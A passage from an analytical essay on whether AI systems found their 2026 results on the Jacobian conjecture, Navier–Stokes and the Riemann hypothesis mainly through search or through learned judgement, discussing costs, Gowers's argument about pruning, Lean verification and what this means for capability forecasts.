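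This description fits the Jacobian map much better than the other three results. In the Ramsey problem, two colours are enough to join five points without making a single-coloured triangle, with a pentagon in one colour and the star inside it in the other. Replacing each point with a copy of the whole pattern, in two new colours, gives 25 points with four colours, and repeating this gives 5^(k/2) points with k colours. A computer might find a better starting pattern, but the number of points would still grow only exponentially when that pattern was repeated. To show faster growth, a solver needs a construction that keeps improving as the number of colours rises, and a proof that it does.

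The other two results also required proofs. A proof that a group is not sofic has to rule out approximations by decks of every size, and the unit distance result concerns infinitely many arrangements. A program that only generated objects and tested them could not have established any of the three, though a model might have searched among constructions and proofs.

### The Jacobian map, and how large a blind search would be

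Alpöge's map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point (P, Q, R), where

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A map meets the conjecture's condition if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volume near a point, and it is negative if the map also produces a mirror image. Near the origin, P, Q and R are roughly z, y and 2x, so the map swaps two coordinates and doubles one of them, which gives a determinant of −2. Surprisingly, the determinant is −2 everywhere else too.

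A little arithmetic shows that the map has no inverse. At (1, 0, 2), the product xy is 0, so P = 2, Q = 3 × 2 = 6 and R = 2 − 2 = 0. At (0, 6, −142), xy is again 0, so P = −142 + 36 × 4 = 2, Q = 6 and R = 0. Both points go to (2, 6, 0), as does (−1, 3, 11).

Alpöge's map has degree 7, and its 360 coefficients are whole numbers from −3 to 12. A program that searched for it by trying every whole number from −12 to 12 for each coefficient would have 25^360 candidates to test, or about 10^503. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second for the age of the universe would get through fewer than 10^36. Some of the other candidates are counterexamples too, but they would have to be extremely common for the search to work.

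The calculation rules out only a search that uses no knowledge of the problem. benn's *Brute intelligence* quotes a message from Tao's discussion of the map with ChatGPT, in which Tao pointed out a symmetry. If we double x, halve y and quarter z, then P falls to a quarter, Q falls to a half and R doubles. Few terms fit this pattern, so a solver that looked only for maps with the symmetry would have far fewer coefficients to find.

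| Maps considered | Coefficients to find | Candidates, with 25 values for each |
|---|---|---|
| All maps of degree up to 7 | 360 | about 10^503 |
| Only those with the symmetry | 26 | about 10^36 |
| Only those with the symmetry and no higher power of z than the first | 20 | about 10^28 |

A solver doesn't have to guess the remaining coefficients either, because requiring a constant determinant gives equations for them.

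### Two shorter routes to the map

Van den Essen showed how someone could have found the map with elementary algebra, by making the simplest choice at every stage. He started from the fact that no component of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two simpler polynomials. So if a component factors this way and the determinant is constant, the map must be a counterexample. His former student Stefan Maubach had pointed out that Alpöge's R is such a product, since x divides it.

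He therefore fixed one component as x + x²y + x³z, which also has x as a factor. He wrote the other two as a + bz and c + dz, where a, b, c and d are unknown polynomials in x and y. The determinant then has no power of z higher than z². For it to be constant, the coefficients of z² and z must be zero, and he dealt with them one at a time.

The z² part vanishes if b = u³ and d = xu², for any polynomial u. For the z part, the simplest choice that could work was u = 1 + λxy, where λ was a number still to be found. This suggested setting a = y²p(u) and c = yq(u), where p and q are quadratic polynomials. That left only a few unknown numbers, and the last equation was 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is λ = −2/3. The resulting map is Alpöge's, apart from the scale of the coordinates.

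Van den Essen made about eight choices in his derivation. If each had ten plausible options, there would be 100 million combinations, which is a small search for a computer. However, he started out knowing that a counterexample existed in three dimensions and that one of its components factored. Nobody knew either fact before July 19, so the derivation is evidence that a short route to the counterexample exists, but not that it was easy to find.

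His judgement sometimes misled him even with the answer in front of him. At first he thought it was too much to hope that the simpler polynomial x + x²y could be part of a three-dimensional counterexample, but it could. Gowers similarly suggested, in a comment that Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* reproduces, that people may have missed the counterexample in the unit distance problem partly because they thought the conjecture was true. On problems where experts dismiss the approach that leads to the answer, a solver that can spend time on unlikely ideas has an advantage, even if its judgement is no better than theirs.

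Tao's explanation of the map starts with the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic. So three different pairs have the same product, just as three points go to one under Alpöge's map. But if the two polynomials in a pair have no root in common, we can still tell which factors of the product came from which polynomial after a small change to them. Multiplication is therefore reversible near every such pair, though not overall.

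This largely explains how all 1,329 coefficients can vanish as required, because they do so for the same reason. The remaining obstacle is that the pairs don't form an ordinary three-dimensional space. The linear polynomial az + bw and the quadratic cz² + dzw + ew² have five coefficients between them. Tao imposed one equation to prevent common roots and a second to restrict the products to a three-dimensional slice of the space of cubics. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and only one works. On that slice, when a = 0, the equations reduce to bc = 1 and b²c = 1, whose only solution is b = c = 1. Tao called it a "miracle" that the pairs then form an ordinary space, and said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) has since derived a general criterion that picks out the same kind of slice.

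A solver that thought of using multiplication would have had three kinds of slice to try instead of 10^503 maps, although thinking of it may have been the hardest part. Tao built on a geometric explanation that Andy Jiang had posted, also with help from AI, the day after the announcement. The map is also one of many counterexamples. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) recounts that Gallagher published an infinite family of them on July 20, and constructs others in every dimension above two. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

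### What we know about how the models found them

Blumberg's reaction was almost the opposite of Tao's. He told Mashable, in remarks that benn quotes, that the result had not changed his view of what AI can do. He expected AI to find a counterexample if it was concise and people had missed it only because searching was "a pain". The map is concise, with only 16 terms when multiplied out. But Blumberg didn't say that the search would be blind, so his view, like Lee's, is compatible with Tao's.

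"Brute intelligence" is benn's name for something in between, in which a model makes dozens or hundreds of educated guesses, tests them and adjusts. We have been calling this guided search. In benn's example, Dmitry Rybin, a mathematician and startup founder, used ChatGPT to disprove another conjecture. Rybin told it to make a breakthrough and then sent three more messages, which mostly told it to keep going until it had a complete counterexample. Beyond choosing the problem, Rybin gave almost no mathematical guidance, so the guidance must have come from the model.

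Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic released the conversation or the chain of thought behind the Jacobian map. *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a post by SonOfLilit on the forum Hacker News, describes an attempt to reconstruct how the map was found. SonOfLilit, who is not a mathematician, showed the map to one copy of Claude Fable and had it write hints for a second copy that had not seen it. The hints included working in three dimensions, looking for a map that sends three points to one, and combining two simpler functions whose determinants cancel. With enough hints, the second copy found a counterexample. This suggests that Fable can find the map quickly once it has the right idea, but the first copy based its hints on the map it had been shown.

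Another forum user, j2kun, passed on a suggestion from a conversation with Claude that the model had started from a near-counterexample published by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin in 1999. That map uses ratios of polynomials, so it doesn't refute the conjecture, and the model would still have had to convert it into a map that uses only polynomials. The suggestion is plausible, but it is a guess, because Claude has no memory of the original work.

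OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of all the tokens needed to find the ten August solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 a problem. If tokens cost $20 per million, $200 would buy ten million, enough for about 120 chains of thought as long as Claude Opus 4.6's average failed attempt on HorizonMath. That allows a good deal of trial and error, but far less than the millions of attempts that some older computer discoveries needed.

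OpenAI may have searched more than this, because it doesn't say whether the figure includes failed runs. The figure also excludes attempts at other problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each. Google DeepMind was more open about its failures. Quanta Magazine reports that in May one of its agents solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars a problem. That 2.5% success rate is better evidence of what a model can do than any list of famous successes, although most of the Erdős problems were much less important than the unit distance problem.

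OpenAI also released the model's account of how it found each August solution. Like the abridged chain of thought for the unit distance proof, these accounts may leave out most of the dead ends.

### Gowers's argument about pruning

In his post of August 12, Gowers asks why nearly all of the most famous problems that models had solved by then involved counterexamples. He rejects the explanation that models are especially good at proving statements of the form "there exists an object such that…", because a statement's logical form doesn't determine whether its proof counts as a counterexample. Vinogradov's theorem, for example, states that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is the sum of three primes. This is formally an existence statement, but nobody calls the result a counterexample, and the difficulty lay in finding the three primes.

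Gowers compares this with Gluskin's 1981 result about normed spaces, which are spaces with a particular way of measuring length. Mathematicians had a measure of how different two such spaces are, and knew that in n dimensions it is never more than n. Gluskin showed that, for some constant c, there are two spaces in every dimension n that differ by at least cn. The result's logical form is very similar to that of Vinogradov's, but the hard part was constructing the spaces, so mathematicians think of it as an example. Ordinary proofs also involve finding things, such as a stronger statement that is easier to prove by induction.

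Whether a result counts as a counterexample also depends on what people expected. Gowers doubts that many experts strongly believed every group was sofic. He had once tried to prove what turned out to be the right answer to the Ramsey problem, so he saw OpenAI's result as an example of something he had weakly expected.

His own explanation is that models do well with certain methods of finding examples because they know a lot of mathematics and are fast enough to make many failed attempts. As evidence, he notes that experts are often amazed by a solution at first, then decide that the approach wasn't very novel and that a suitable person could have found it with a small hint. In an earlier post, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, he wrote that arguments that seem clever often turn out to have precedents, but that a lot of good human mathematics also combines existing ideas.

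The experts' reactions are weak evidence about how much a model searched, because a solution can look easy afterwards whether it took one attempt or ten thousand, as van den Essen's derivation illustrates. The reactions are better evidence that the models used familiar ideas.

Gowers lists eight ways of looking for an example. He expects models to be well suited to four of them: trying standard examples, choosing an object at random, choosing a "generic" object that avoids all special cases, and building an object bit by bit to meet an endless list of easy requirements. Three others depend more on judging whether an approach is making progress: adjusting a guess that failed, trying to prove that no example exists and learning from what goes wrong, and leaving parts of the object open until it is clear from the argument what they have to be. He thinks people may still have an advantage with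 these three when the search tree is too large for moderate ability and brute force, but someone with a good sense of progress can prune most of it. He doesn't assign the eighth method, combining standard examples by standard constructions, to either group.

Van den Essen derived the Jacobian map by leaving things open, specifying u, p, q and λ only once the equations determined them. The map can therefore be found by a method that Gowers considers harder for models. If Fable used that method, the result is evidence against Gowers's explanation, but it fits his explanation well if Fable tried small changes to Vitushkin's map until one worked.

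Gowers's doubts about the models' judgement come partly from his own experience. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often suggested approaches to open problems that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It also tended to say it had reduced his question to a narrower one. He found this less encouraging after five such reductions had led to no obvious progress.

He gives two reasons why better judgement might not develop automatically. Models learn from tidied-up proofs that leave out how they were found, and a solver with enough compute for brute force has less incentive to prune its search. The first reason seems weaker for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning also trains them on their own attempts, much as Gowers says people learn research by doing it. The second is more convincing, because a reward for correct answers encourages pruning only when the model would otherwise run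 out of tokens.

Gowers concedes that models may acquire this judgement through ordinary training within a year or two, and he doesn't claim to have a scientific answer. He also accepts that they can prove difficult theorems, though he thought most of these were less impressive than the best counterexamples. At least six of OpenAI's ten August results were theorems in the ordinary sense, including new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions.

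One test he proposes is to give weaker models, partly shielded from the mathematical literature, a carefully designed set of problems and see which they solve. Without the shielding, an idea that seems to come from deep thought may have come from an old paper. He would also extend his proposed training penalty for dead ends to answers taken from the literature.

A proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him. That solution gave far better limits on the size of cap sets than anyone had before, with a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and mathematicians rushed to find out what else the method could do. More generally, he is looking for methods that are new and surprising, seem beautiful and natural in hindsight, and would be hard to find by accident.

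The unit distance result already meets part of this standard. Gowers wrote in May that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Soon afterwards, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. It is less clear that the construction seems natural, since Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called it "intimidating". Even a beautiful proof could be the one success among thousands of failed attempts, so we could learn more about pruning from Gowers's standard if the company also published how many attempts the model made.

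## What do the Navier–Stokes, October and Riemann proofs show?

Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled two of the most famous open problems in mathematics and several hundred others. OpenAI assigned about 10,000 agents to the Navier–Stokes equations, then solved most of the October problems by giving one agent one prompt. Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for several weeks.

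| | Navier–Stokes (September) | October release | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 10,000 at once | Usually one per problem | Not disclosed |
| Time | 88 hours | Computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | About six weeks |
| Output tokens | About 130 billion | Very roughly 1 to 20 million per result | Not disclosed |
| What people did | Chose the problems, moved agents between them, arranged for groups to share ideas | Chose the problems and wrote the prompts | Alpöge chose the approach and guided the early work |
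| Form of the proof | Written proof and Lean | Written proofs, 42% also in Lean by October 10 | Lean only |

### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. A smooth force pushing a fluid at rest can create a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up until the equations break down.

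One such fluid is enough to settle the question, so the result is a kind of counterexample. But checking it takes far more work than checking the Jacobian map, where one can put numbers into a formula. The proof has to show that several quantities grow without limit and still cancel so exactly that the outside force stays smooth.

OpenAI started work on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It used a model it had begun training four days earlier. Groups of agents worked on every Millennium problem still open and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave different groups different official versions of the problem. Solving version A or B would prove that the fluid stays smooth, and solving C or D would prove that it can break down. The system could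 therefore pursue both answers without first judging which was more likely.

Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. After about 50 hours, they proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity even with no outside force. This result led OpenAI's researchers to decide that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler proof, and later gave them a newer version of the model. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and after a while used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received this help. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write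 and check the Lean version.

The run resembles AlphaZero's tree search, with whole approaches in place of moves. Groups explored different branches, and OpenAI moved its computing power to one of them after the Euler proof made it look better. Unlike in AlphaZero's search, people made that decision. The agents came up with the shared ideas, but without these people the system would have needed its own way to recognize that the Euler result mattered for Navier–Stokes.

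The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion on all the problems. Willison calculated that 300 billion would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. The real cost may differ because the model was not on sale, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives also spoke of "millions of dollars". OpenAI has not reported a run with fewer agents, so we can't tell whether it needed all 10,000.

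The agents also had a strategy to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most specialists were looking for singularities with computer simulations, these two combined infinitely many layers, each a flow without a singularity. The combined flow has a singularity, but the forces on the layers add up to a force that isn't smooth, which the prize problem doesn't allow. The remaining problem, finding layers whose combined force is smooth, was still hard but much narrower than the original.

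Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been using the same strategy and had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning of their progress and adopting their method. Bubeck replied that the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although their Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair published it, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

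Even the rumour may have guided the search a little. OpenAI believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, but the pair had solved the Euler problem instead. A team that thinks somebody has just solved a problem has good reason to spend millions of dollars on it, and most mathematicians who worked on Navier–Stokes had no such encouragement.

### One agent, one prompt

On October 6, OpenAI released the same model's results on 372 more open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens,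 or $100 to $1,000. The average October result therefore took about as many tokens as one of the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents, which averaged about 13 million each.

Twenty million tokens would be enough for about 240 attempts as long as Claude Opus 4.6's average failed attempt on HorizonMath, and one million for about 12. In the toy example, a solver that finds a 300-step proof once in 240 attempts must pick the right move about 98% of the time. The 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would be enough for 1.6 million attempts, but a solver that needed all of them would still have to pick the right move 95% of the time. These percentages are only illustrations, because real proofs have many routes and the Navier–Stokes agents shared their work. But they show that one run can use thousands of times as much computing power as another while both depend almost entirely on good judgement at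 each step.

The three-hour average seems to cover only the successes. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it produced results on about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases, so by their count the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. If failures took as long as successes, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing power for every result. This is still very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

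How many more problems the model could solve with repeated attempts depends on how its 9% success rate was spread across them. If it had a 9% chance on every problem, ten independent attempts at each would solve about 60% of them. If it was certain to solve some and had no chance on the rest, more attempts would add nothing. The truth is probably in between, as it was on the tests where Schaeffer and colleagues measured success on each problem. OpenAI could find out by running the model on the failed problems again.

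Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, so models are clearly good at more than the kind of result Gowers was trying to explain in August. The percentage doesn't show that proofs are easier for models than counterexamples, because we don't know how many of the 4,000 problems could have had a counterexample. The 78 may also leave out some results that depend on finding a clever object. For instance, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists new methods for multiplying whole numbers and for computing the Fourier transform, both slightly faster than any before. Each is a construction but need not be a counterexample.

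A proof from later in October is stronger evidence. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, limits how sharply waves can focus, and because it covers all waves, a model can't prove it by finding one example. It implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. People had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that its models proved local smoothing on October 18 and had the proof in Lean the next day.

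By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 October proofs and repaired 14, together under 5%. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research mathematics. The count is also evidence about how the model works, because over half of the proofs had no complete Lean version at the time. A system that tries things at random and relies on a strict verifier should do badly without one. If most of the unverified proofs hold up, the model must have been fairly good at recognising a correct argument. But the count may rise as people read more of the proofs, and OpenAI may have screened the model's answers before publishing them.

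The release contains little direct evidence of how the model found its proofs. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, with ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues object to the repository calling these compressed summaries "reasoning traces". For the other results, nobody outside the company can see which approaches the model tried and dropped.

One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The points where it equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Apart from some well-understood ones, all of these zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that those in the strip all lie on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver along each edge. The model excluded them from an eighth of the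 strip on each side. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing power, so it is not an example of what a single prompt can do with little computing power.

Some of the proofs seem to contain ideas that the experts had not considered. The Unique Games Conjecture, which the model proved, implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find even a slightly better approximate answer than a standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a method of encoding information. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code she already had in mind. A new code is hard to explain as retrieval, unless the model found it in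 an obscure paper. But the code's novelty doesn't show whether the model went straight to it or tried a hundred others first.

### Alpöge and Claude

Anthropic had given Claude the Riemann hypothesis in August, but Claude failed to prove it. Claude found a lower bound instead, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product. In the successful attempt, a mathematician helped much more. In a passage of his announcement quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge says that as a student he secretly planned to work on the hypothesis decades later, and tried to learn every tool he might need.

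Alpöge says he found a simplified setting that combined two quite different ideas, then guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, runs from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to a proof on November 16 of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions than the original.

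Of Claude's suggestions, Alpöge thought mathematicians would be most astonished by one about a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves. To show that a curve has few points, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point of a curve is a zero repeated ten times, the curve has at most 100 points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers, so the method doesn't carry over directly to the primes.

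The new proof imitates the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, the chain needs about √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge wrote "And yet, what else could it be?" after Claude suggested this length.

This looks like learned inference, because the idea is specific, it worked, and an expert found it surprising at first and natural later. But Alpöge chose this moment from what he says were tens like it, and he doesn't say how many of Claude's suggestions failed. He may also have told Claude which unfinished arguments looked promising. Such feedback would greatly reduce the search, and Lean can't provide it.

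In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have achieved it alone. Alpöge's account supports Marcus on how much guidance Claude received, but gives weaker support to his claim about what AI could not have done. Claude failed in August, but that was an earlier attempt with less to build on, and OpenAI's agents spent only a few days on the hypothesis in September before their researchers moved them to Navier–Stokes. The October results show that models can prove hard theorems from a single prompt, though none of those theorems was as hard as the Riemann Hypothesis.

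The chain of theta lifts seems to be a new technique, although Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced none. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description better fits a new connection. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know that much number theory well, so Claude's breadth of knowledge may have helped as much as its speed.

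Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has disclosed how much computing power the proof took. The length of the Lean files sets a rough minimum. At 15 tokens a line, writing 17 million lines once would take about 250 million tokens, eight times as many as Claude used for its August result. The total, including failed approaches, could be anywhere above that.

### Long proofs and long searches

People have often treated the length of the Riemann proof as a sign of brute force. Alpöge encouraged this by announcing that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages. Three days later he said that the number was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He added that most of the material was probably unnecessary, and *« C’était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that he also called the code full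 of junk.

He seems to have been right about the junk. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short edition passed every check, including six separate proof-checkers. Five days of editing had therefore removed more than 99% of the original, so the original's length is a very poor measure of the argument's difficulty.

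Shortening a proof doesn't change how much searching it took to find. EQP's proof about Robbins algebras is only 13 lines long, but it took millions of attempts to find. A person multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand would fill many pages without searching for anything. Measuring how much Claude searched would require its failed attempts, which the Lean files don't record. Some of the junk may be left over from approaches Claude abandoned, and researchers could look for this by comparing the long version with the short one.

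A very long proof is also less surprising because Lean can check each lemma separately. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the original contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Suppose Claude needed ten attempts on average to prove each one. It would then need about 8 million attempts in total. If Lean could check only the finished proof, Claude would need about 10^819,000 attempts to get them all right at once. Once a plan exists, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of lemmas, and a solver with only moderate judgement can prove a great many of them.

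The plan is harder to find by trial and error, because 819,000 true lemmas are useless if they don't lead to the theorem. So the proof may well combine a lot of routine trial and error on the details with a few very good decisions about which lemmas to aim for. Alpöge's account suggests that he made some of those decisions and Claude made others.

The proof reminded Marcus of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he called an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. He published this on November 22, the day before Alpöge corrected the page count. We know how many positions Deep Blue examined, but nobody has published a comparable figure for Claude. Claude is also a general-purpose model, whereas Deep Blue only played chess. Marcus's stronger point is that the work relied heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that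 people built over several years. Few other fields have anything like either, so the same method may be much less effective elsewhere.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has spent years putting mathematics into Lean, warned before the Riemann announcement that it isn't enough for an AI-written proof to run without errors. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists his four questions: does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it exploit a bug in Lean? A proof could fail on the first if a definition had been changed, unnoticed, so that the theorem became trivial. The Riemann proof passed on all four, partly because Mathlib already contained a human-written statement of the hypothesis. When Buzzard wrote, many of the October proofs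 had not been fully tested.

None of these questions concerns how a model found a proof or whether anyone can follow it. A Lean file may not even match the written proof that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written one. The theorem is still proved, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But someone who studies the written proof to learn how the agents reasoned may be reading a different argument from the one Lean checked.

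Tao ranks recent results by how "digested" they are, meaning how far people have turned them into something readable, and puts the Riemann proof at the undigested end. Maier wrote on November 23 that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. By then Rubinstein had used Claude, Codex and Gemini to draft a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that Rubinstein has yet to prove in ordinary mathematical language. It is far from a complete explanation, but it is a lot of progress for two days.

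In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that it is essential for a proof to be intelligible and for mathematicians to be able to share its ideas. Such a proof lets a mathematician see for herself why a theorem is true. With 17 million lines of code, she has to trust the software. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes and that formal proofs are better at establishing certainty, but they object that certainty was only part of what mathematicians wanted.

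Many mathematicians would agree with them about that. "Empty" still seems too strong, because thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and every one that needs only the versions proved here is now a theorem. Readability also doesn't guarantee that a proof is right. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months, but within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo had not considered the draft ready, but the episode shows how hard it is for people to check a long argument by reading it.

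The main weakness of De Toffoli and Duede's argument, for the dispute about reasoning, is that it concerns what readers get from a proof, not how its author found it. A brilliant mathematician can write a paper that nobody can follow, while a program can find an easily explained proof by chance. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, but the two later verified the result in Lean.

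Bad writing is at least part of the problem. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, partly because it cites earlier work without explaining why it applies. When she asked Astra what one part of the construction achieves, it put together a clear statement from claims scattered throughout the paper. So the paper already contained at least some of the explanation she wanted, though a model could extract it more easily than she could. That is some evidence that the proof contains an intelligible argument, but Astra could have extracted the explanation whether the other model had reasoned its way to the proof or found it after a long search.

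## What does the answer mean for forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasters could learn a lot from the failed attempts behind the proofs of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published almost none of them. Costs are easier to observe, and the two accounts of how models solve problems lead to different predictions about costs.

Suppose models get their results mainly by search, and one needs 1,000 attempts to solve a problem with a certain number of steps that depend on one another. A problem with twice as many steps then takes a million attempts, and one with three times as many takes a billion. Every tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of steps to the problems a model can solve, so progress follows spending and slows when the money or the chips run out. Gains are also limited to fields where a machine can check answers, because without a verifier nobody can pick out the one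 successful attempt.

If the models rely on learned inference, a problem twice as deep would cost about twice as much to solve, because the model would have about twice as many steps to write. Developers would pay mainly for training, and using a model would get cheaper as they learned to fit the same judgement into smaller models. That judgement may also carry over to related work that no machine can check.

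| | Mostly search | Mostly learned inference |
|---|---|---|
| A problem twice as deep | Squares the number of attempts | Costs about twice as much |
| Main source of progress | More attempts, better verifiers | Better training |
| Cost of solving the same problem a year later | Falls about as fast as the price of computing | Can fall much faster |
| Fields that gain | Those with a good verifier | Also related fields without one |

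Real systems probably lie between the two columns, so a forecaster also has to estimate how quickly the guidance is improving.

### Small gains at every step

In the toy example, an n-step proof takes (1/p)^n attempts on average, where p is the chance of getting each step right. Raising p even slightly, such as from 90% to 95%, greatly reduces the attempts needed for a long proof because the reduction compounds with every step.

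| Steps in the proof | Attempts at 90% | Attempts at 95% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 4.7 | 5-fold |
| 100 | 37,600 | 170 | 220-fold |
| 300 | 5 × 10^13 | 4.8 million | 11 million-fold |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of proof that a solver can find with a given number of attempts. Doubling the number of attempts gives the 90% solver fewer than seven extra steps. Steady improvement can also look like a sudden jump. With 1,000 attempts, a solver is likely to find a 100-step proof once its accuracy per step passes about 93.3%, and a forecaster who saw only successes and failures would have little warning.

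Real models show something like this pattern. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. For a model of a given size, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew, as the formula predicts. Larger models could handle larger problems, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the size of problem it could handle. Larger models also didn't use fewer tokens. Increasing size alone therefore looks like an inefficient way to improve the steps, although these models all had similar training, and better training might help more.

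A solver that follows a correct method but slips on 1% of its steps also has a success rate that falls exponentially as problems get longer, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so the fall isn't itself a sign of search. Both kinds of solver therefore need exponentially more computation on longer problems unless they can find and fix mistakes along the way. Lean makes this possible for the separate lemmas of a long proof, and reasoning models can do some of it by checking their own work. The combinatorial explosion that Gowers worries about is most likely on problems where a solver can test only the finished answer and can't reliably tell whether it is getting closer.

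### Did companies buy their gains with longer answers?

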